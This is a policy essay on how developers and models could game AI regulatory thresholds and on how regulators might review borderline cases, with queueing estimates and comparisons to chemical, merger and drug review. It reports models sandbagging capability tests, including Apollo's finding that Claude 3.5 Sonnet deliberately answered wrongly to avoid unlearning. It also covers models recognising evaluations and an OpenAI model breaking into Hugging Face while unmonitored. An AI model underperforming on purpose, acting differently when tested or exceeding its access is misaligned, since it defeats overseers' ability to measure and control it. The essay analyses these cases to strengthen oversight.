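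The EU AI Act counts the compute that a developer spends on generating training examples, but not the compute used to train the model that generates them. A small model trained on a large model's output can therefore benefit from much more compute than the Act counts. Suppose a large model has a trillion parameters and took 10^26 operations to train. Generating a trillion tokens (word fragments) of examples with it takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on those examples and four trillion other tokens takes about 3 × 10^24. The total that counts for the smaller model is about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold.

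New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The rule is sensible when a developer distils its own model, but it is harder to apply when the training examples come from another company's product or from a public collection whose origin nobody recorded.

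Compute spent when a model is used does not count toward a training-compute threshold. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, an attacker who can tell which attempt worked has a 92% chance of getting at least one from 50 independent attempts. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also gain ability from compute used after training. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act's threshold may miss this source of ability unless officials interpret "cumulative compute used for training" quite broadly. Caputo was writing when many researchers thought that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The argument holds even if they were wrong, because a developer can increase compute both in training and in use.

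Developers do most of this for commercial reasons, not to game the categories. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they improve reasoning because customers want better answers. These ordinary motives make abuse hard to prove. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations can say that it ran out of budget, whereas a company that sells itself for $49.9 million with a suspicious side payment leaves evidence of its motive in the contract.

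### Scoring below a capability threshold

A developer has less direct control over a capability score than over its compute budget, but it runs the test and can lower the score through ordinary-looking choices. It might allow the model one attempt at each task instead of ten, leave out a useful tool, or stop a long task early.

A developer could also train the model to do badly on safety tests. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give poor answers on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The models still did well on general tests. A regulator that tested such a model without the password would conclude that it was safe. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little more training on good worked examples often restored hidden abilities. Inspectors could use that method, but only if the developer let them train the model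 as well as question it.

Volkswagen gamed emissions rules by installing software in about 11 million diesel cars. The software detected official tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. If the test procedure for AI models is fixed and published, developers can likewise identify the conditions in which their models need to comply.

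A developer could keep a model below a threshold by running several tests and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score is 52, the threshold is 50, and each of five reasonable tests has a random error of about five points. Any one test has roughly a one-in-three chance of giving a score below 50. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 88%. The developer could report that test's result accurately even though the model's true score is above the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator could make developers name their tests before running them and report every result.

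Safeguards also make a large difference to test scores. If a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of them, the public version might score 30. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, and a tiered rule should require every developer to do the same. Otherwise a developer could move down a tier by adding a filter that attackers might soon bypass.

A model may score just below a threshold because its developer made it safer, so such a score doesn't prove cheating. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. The model's knowledge of the subject stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far longer than in models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. The model could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. A regulator should want developers to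 respond to a biology threshold this way, and should reward a score that stays low after further training and when the model is tested with reference material.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A category's wording can determine how a model is treated even when nobody disputes the model's score. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

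A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of ignoring what the rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If it hadn't, it broke both its own commitment and California's SB 53.

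OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

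Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, disputed this reply because he thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project also objected that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

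OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant, and its caution about the rating is some evidence of good faith. But the rating mattered less because OpenAI interpreted its consequences narrowly, and outsiders learned of that interpretation only when the model was released. A regulator could borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Developers would then have a reason to clarify ambiguous terms before a launch depended on them.

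A similar argument followed the Hugging Face break-in. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that "it looks awfully like" the internal model responsible had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The definition mattered more this time, because a Critical rating restricts development as well as release.

### Developers that rewrite their thresholds

A developer that writes its own rules can also change them. Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels and said the company would pause if it could not make a model at the next level safe. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that GovAI calls the most significant update yet. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, partly because an executive thought it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". That is a serious reason, since a pause by one company might just hand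 the lead to a less careful competitor. But the change also made the threshold much weaker as models were getting closer to it.

Other changes are harder to characterise, because more precise definitions can make a policy stricter, looser or simply easier to apply. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research into two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

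OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026, 11 days after it said that Astra might be Critical. The timing looks bad because the old rules restricted work on Critical models. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes at least one change that made the rules stricter. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, so the requirement is unlikely to be just for show.

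Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so each could relax its standards because the others had. The researchers point out that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a log explaining its changes. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

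Common thresholds in law would end most of developers' freedom to set category boundaries. If developers keep some of it, the regulator could rate each model under the definitions in force when its training began. An exception could let stricter definitions apply at once, while looser ones would apply only to models whose training began later. But a badly drafted threshold would then stay in force for months after people had noticed the mistake.

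### Telling gaming from honest error

Suppose Larkspur gives a model 100 hacking tasks, chosen at random from a large collection, and the threshold is a success rate of 50%. The model solves 44. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05,

or about five percentage points. If every true success rate seemed equally likely before the test (a "flat prior"), there is still a chance of between 11% and 12% that the model's true rate is above 50%. So Larkspur could do everything properly, certify the model as below the threshold, and be wrong about one time in nine.

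The error can be larger for a model whose true rate is slightly above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 54% will solve fewer than half of 100 tasks about 18% of the time. If the regulator fined every developer whose model later turned out to be over the threshold, it would punish many of them for bad luck. Testing on more tasks reduces the error. If the model had solved 176 of 400 tasks, the same 44%, the chance that its true rate was above 50% would be under 1%.

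This calculation accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. It assumes that the testers elicited everything the model could do and that the tasks resemble the real danger. Weak elicitation can only lower a score, so the real chance of being over the threshold is higher than calculated. Weak elicitation can also be an honest mistake. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not under the monitoring that might have caught it. According to the company's chief scientist, quoted by Constantin, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

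A single score of 44 therefore can't show whether a developer cheated, but a series of scores might. If developers report honestly, models close to the threshold should land on either side of it about equally often. The chance that eight such models would all land just below it is 1 in 256. Merger researchers had thousands of deals to work with, but few companies build frontier models. With only three filings, the chance that all of them would land just below the threshold is 1 in 8, which is too high to prove anything.

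An inspector would do better to check the developer's records for how many times the testers ran each test, whether they dropped a tool after it raised the score, and whether anyone objected. Honest testers usually try harder after a surprisingly low result. If Larkspur's testers kept working for three weeks after a score of 52 and stopped as soon as they got 44, the regulator would have good reason to rerun the test on its own.

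### Models that suspect a test

A model can distort a test result without its developer's help. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the wider problem.

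A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures from tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the results.

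These figures come from tests of conduct, but a model could also underperform on the tests of ability that capability thresholds depend on. In experiments by Apollo Research in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers in an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The researchers designed the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often it does. Still, a developer could file an honest certificate based on a score that its model had lowered. Further training on the tasks can recover an ability that a developer has hidden, and it may also recover one that the model is holding back.

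### Making the boundaries harder to game

A safety margin is the simplest protection. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, a model that scores 39 has only about a 1.4% chance of a true rate above the threshold, again assuming good elicitation. The invented rule for Heron sends scores of 40 to 60 to the regulator for this reason. A developer can still aim for 39, but a model whose true rate is 50% would need to lose 11 points, which takes a much more obvious distortion than losing one. A margin also means more consultations. If scores are evenly spread, widening the zone to 30–60 would increase them by half.

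Using several triggers helps prevent gaming if meeting any one of them brings a model under the rule. California's "large" group covers only companies above both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a company can escape by staying under either one. A rule covering any model above either a compute or a capability threshold would be much harder to avoid, because a distilled model might fall below the first but not the second. The EU comes close, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. Caputo expects officials to rely mostly on the compute threshold in practice, though, because it is the only trigger they can use to identify which models to examine.

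Developers would find it harder to prepare for tests that the regulator wrote and kept secret. The regulator would have to replace the tasks regularly, because a company that submits several models will learn from the results what the tests reward. It would also need a legal right to run the tests, since secret tests are little protection if a developer can skip them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the testers. Anthropic broke no rule, since submission is voluntary.

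Anti-splitting rules bar a developer from dividing one large project into several small ones. The EU treats everything built from one large training run as a single model, and American merger rules disregard any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid a notice. An AI law could likewise add up the compute of related training runs and count a distilled model together with its parent. Evidence from mergers suggests such rules would have limited effect, since companies kept pricing deals just under the threshold despite the ban. Exemptions also need care, because if open-weight models are exempt, as the White House framework reportedly provides, a developer could avoid review by publishing the weights.

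A secret threshold like the NSA's removes the target altogether, but it also removes the self-certified tier, which makes the system cheap.

De Mooy's combination of a public threshold and secret tests would keep that tier and much of the protection. The regulator could also pick, say, one in five self-certified models at random for a full retest, using its own tasks and with the safeguards off. Models scoring just outside the borderline zone would have higher odds of selection, so a developer that had worked to bring its model's score down to 39 would face a better-than-average chance of a retest.

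## Can regulators review the borderline cases?

Regulators need people who can run random retests and handle consultations about scores like Heron's 46 in biology. The United States, Britain and the EU each have a public body that tests frontier models or could. Only the EU's body can force a developer to cooperate, but it probably has the least testing experience.

| | Money | Staff | Can it demand a model? | Tests so far |
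|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Enough money for about 43 experts at most | No | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | Few, if any, made public |

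### What the money buys

CAISI's budget is small however one counts it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The think tank IFP reaches $15 million for fiscal 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund spread over two years. It estimates that one technical expert costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 experts if CAISI spent nothing on computing, contractors or support staff. (In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most proposals to expand it use the older name.)

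CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That is about two a month since its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, which it needs to review capabilities. But the total includes evaluations of models that were already public, and an evaluation may cover only one kind of ability, so it doesn't show how many borderline cases CAISI could settle in a year.

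Little is publicly known about how long government tests take. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and about four with GPT-5 before their release in 2025. CAISI's extra testing of GPT-5.6 had to fit into a 13-day preview. These figures show how much time the testers got, which may be less than they needed.

The EU's AI Office has more staff than CAISI could afford, but many write guidance or promote European AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with safety testing. Developers don't have to wait for the Commission's reply to a model report, so a shortage of testers in Brussels would lead to fewer checks rather than longer waits.

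Many people in Washington want to spend more on CAISI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, while cutting the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), and Sexton treats that figure as a minimum.

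IFP made the most detailed estimate, in May 2026. It thinks CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger figure includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running tests and $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. It also covers work a review team wouldn't do, such as representing the United States in standards bodies, and IFP did not design it for a system of compulsory consultation.

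IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years without a major update, so its builders can move on to other work. This seems optimistic for cyber tests, given how quickly Astra beat the AI Security Institute's hardest range. A regulator would have to keep paying people to build harder tests.

### How the queue grows

Borderline models take far more testing than clear cases. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 30%, about 21 tasks will usually separate the two by two standard errors. If the true rate is 46%, it takes about 620 tasks, and reviewers also have to debate whether better elicitation would have closed the gap. Borderline cases can therefore take up most of a regulator's testing time even if they are a small share of all models.

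Take again five developers that each finish 12 models a year. One government team reviews the borderline cases, spends four weeks on each on average and works 48 weeks a year, so it can finish at most 12. The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary a lot, and that the team handles one case at a time in order of arrival. The average wait before a review starts is then

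s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the team's time that reviews take up.

If one model in ten is borderline, the team gets six cases a year, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 4 weeks. If one in six is borderline, it gets ten cases, ρ is about 0.83 and the average wait is 20 weeks. Two-thirds more cases therefore make the wait five times as long.

The review then takes another four weeks on average. About 58% of cases would still be unfinished after 30 days if there were six a year, and about 84% if there were ten. Even if no case had to wait, about a third would miss the 30-day deadline because some reviews would take longer than average.

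The real queue could be shorter or longer than this. If every review took exactly four weeks, the average wait would halve. But developers often launch models in response to each other, so cases would probably arrive in bunches, which would make waits longer.

Widening the borderline zone to 30–60 would increase the number of cases from six a year to nine, which would lengthen the average wait from 4 weeks to 12. A regulator can't sensibly choose a safety margin without knowing how many reviewers it will have.

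With ten cases a year, hiring a second team would cut the average wait from 20 weeks to less than one. A team of six experts would cost about $2.1 million a year, plus computing, based on IFP's figures. Each team would then have no case to review for more than half the year. This spare time keeps the wait short, and the teams could use it to build tests or recheck self-certified models, though budget officials may see it as waste. Finding another six people who can judge a biology file would be harder than funding them.

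There are only about five frontier labs, so government staff might also work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, as Khan suggests in the markup of OpenAI's blueprint.

### Who decides in Washington?

More reviewers would help less if developers didn't know which agency's answer counted. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA decide which models are covered for cyber, but CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests for other dangers as well as cyber. Khan points out that using the government's classified knowledge in evaluations also requires security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

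CAISI has had little stable leadership. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, Axios reported. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

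Control has also been moving towards the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

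President Trump had just added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes his announcement that it would coordinate the federal government's AI effort. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

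Moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it money and attention, and might settle disputes between agencies faster. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could influence its findings, or that officials might soften them to please the industry. Outsiders now have few findings to check, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing.

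If Larkspur, Heron's developer, asked today whether a score of 46 was acceptable, it isn't clear who could give an answer that the rest of the government would respect. What happened with Fable 5 suggests that approval from one group of officials might not bind another.

Congress could settle this by law. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI on a statutory footing, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would have done more. Under Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI could have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, charged fees to auditors and large developers, and paid technical experts above the civil service scale. (Authorising $100 million doesn't provide it,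 since Congress has to appropriate the money separately.)

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft in July, left most of this out. It does not mention CAISI and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it creates only through one line in its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only limited fees.

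The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' frameworks and on licensing IVOs, and to decide which changes to a model count as substantial. The office would also receive developers' unredacted reports. A new office with no staff would struggle to do all this in six months, let alone take on borderline cases. The bill's sponsors were revising it in November, so Congress could still fix this.

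### New chemicals, before and after 2016

The US has tried both default outcomes for new industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did nothing in that time, production could begin. The EPA could extend the review period by up to 90 days for good reason, and companies often agreed to pause the review period because the agency might otherwise restrict the chemical.

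This kept reviews from holding up new chemicals, but the EPA often had little evidence to judge them by. The GAO reported in 2005 that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979, and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly a tenth of them. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety tests. It could require tests, but generally only if it already had some evidence of risk or large-scale exposure. The lack of an EPA objection was therefore weak evidence that a chemical was safe.

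In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA now has to make a formal finding on every new chemical before a company can produce it. The agency still has 90 days, with a possible extension. If it misses the deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't produce the chemical.

By January 2017 the EPA had more than 600 cases under review, about twice the usual number. That August it announced it had cleared the backlog, though environmental groups said it had done so by weakening the reviews. But the GAO found in 2023 that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of new chemical reviews within 90 days. The GAO blamed gaps in workforce planning, while EPA officials said they lacked resources.

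The change in default doesn't explain all of the delay, because the 2016 law also gave the EPA more to examine in each review, including uses the company didn't intend but the agency could reasonably foresee. No chemicals stayed under the old rules to serve as a comparison group, and it will take decades to learn whether the newer chemicals do less harm.

Still, the episode is a warning for an AI law that blocks borderline models by default without funding reviewers. A deadline alone doesn't make reviews faster, and losing a fee was evidently too small a penalty to change that. Blocking by default does expose a staff shortage, because companies complain about every late decision. They may then lobby for a bigger agency or an easier review.

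### Mergers

Under US merger review, companies can complete a deal without explicit approval after the usual 30-day wait, unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department has asked for more information. This "second request" stops the companies from closing until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and a full investigation often takes most of a year. In recent years the agencies have made second requests in only about 2% or 3% of deals.

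| | Review clock | If the agency stays silent | How it gets more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals before 2016 | 90 days | Production can begin | It extends the period, or the company agrees to a pause |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | The chemical stays blocked, and the company normally gets its fee back | The same |
| Mergers | Usually 30 days | The deal can close | It makes a second request, or the companies withdraw and refile |

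Most of the time saved comes from splitting the review into two stages. Suppose an AI regulator spent an average of one week screening each borderline case and gave a quarter of them a further four-week review. Under the assumptions of the earlier queueing example, the average wait at ten cases a year would fall from 20 weeks to about two.

An experienced merger lawyer can often see within days that two companies don't compete. Reviewers of AI models would find it harder to screen a model quickly, because they would have to rely mainly on the developer's own tests. They might do better to check first how hard the developer had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and do a full review only if that effort looked weak.

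The merger system came under strain in fiscal 2021, when filings more than doubled to about 3,500. The FTC began warning some companies by letter that its investigation was still open after the waiting period had ended, and that they would close their deals at their own risk. A similar letter could work for a model on a developer's own servers, but not for one with published weights.

### Ways to shorten the wait

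Charging developers fees is the most direct remedy. At IFP's prices, a six-person team that handled six cases a year would cost about $350,000 a case, excluding computing costs. That is far less than the $100 million that releasing a model three months sooner might be worth in the earlier example. Merger filing fees already range from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $2 million. Paying the fee to the government also keeps the developer from choosing its own reviewer.

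American drug makers have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. In return for the money, the FDA had to accept target deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed the paper's data. If the finding is right, a tight deadline can do harm even when the regulator meets it, because hurried reviewers may approve drugs too easily.

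Agencies can also borrow experts from universities, national laboratories or other parts of government. IFP regards this, along with selling evaluation work to other agencies, as a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for a limited CAISI. Borrowing experts would work better in biology than in AI research, where most leading experts work for the developers. An expert on loan from OpenAI shouldn't review an OpenAI model, and probably shouldn't see a competitor's file either.

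Shared tests would reduce the work in each case. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test for helping government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. If shared tests cut the average review from four weeks to two, the average wait at ten cases a year would fall from 20 weeks to about a week and a half. However, developers can prepare more easily for a shared test, and the company that builds it may have conflicts of interest. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A regulator could use a public test for screening and keep its own tasks for the full review.

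Publishing rulings could reduce the number of cases regulators have to review. The FTC answers companies' questions about whether a deal needs a notice and publishes many of the answers online without naming the companies, so others don't have to ask. An AI regulator could publish its reasons for placing a model above or below a threshold, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If earlier rulings settled four of every ten questions, the average wait would fall from 20 weeks to 4. For this to work, CAISI would have to start publishing again, and the first few rulings would need extra care because developers would rely on them.

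Pausing the clock does the least to shorten the queue because it neither adds reviewers nor reduces their work, but it can still prevent the release of a model that nobody has examined. If the regulator could pause the clock once, for up to 30 days, by asking the developer a specific question, the share of reviews unfinished at the deadline would fall from about 58% to 34% at six cases a year. At ten cases a year, it would fall only from about 84% to 70%.
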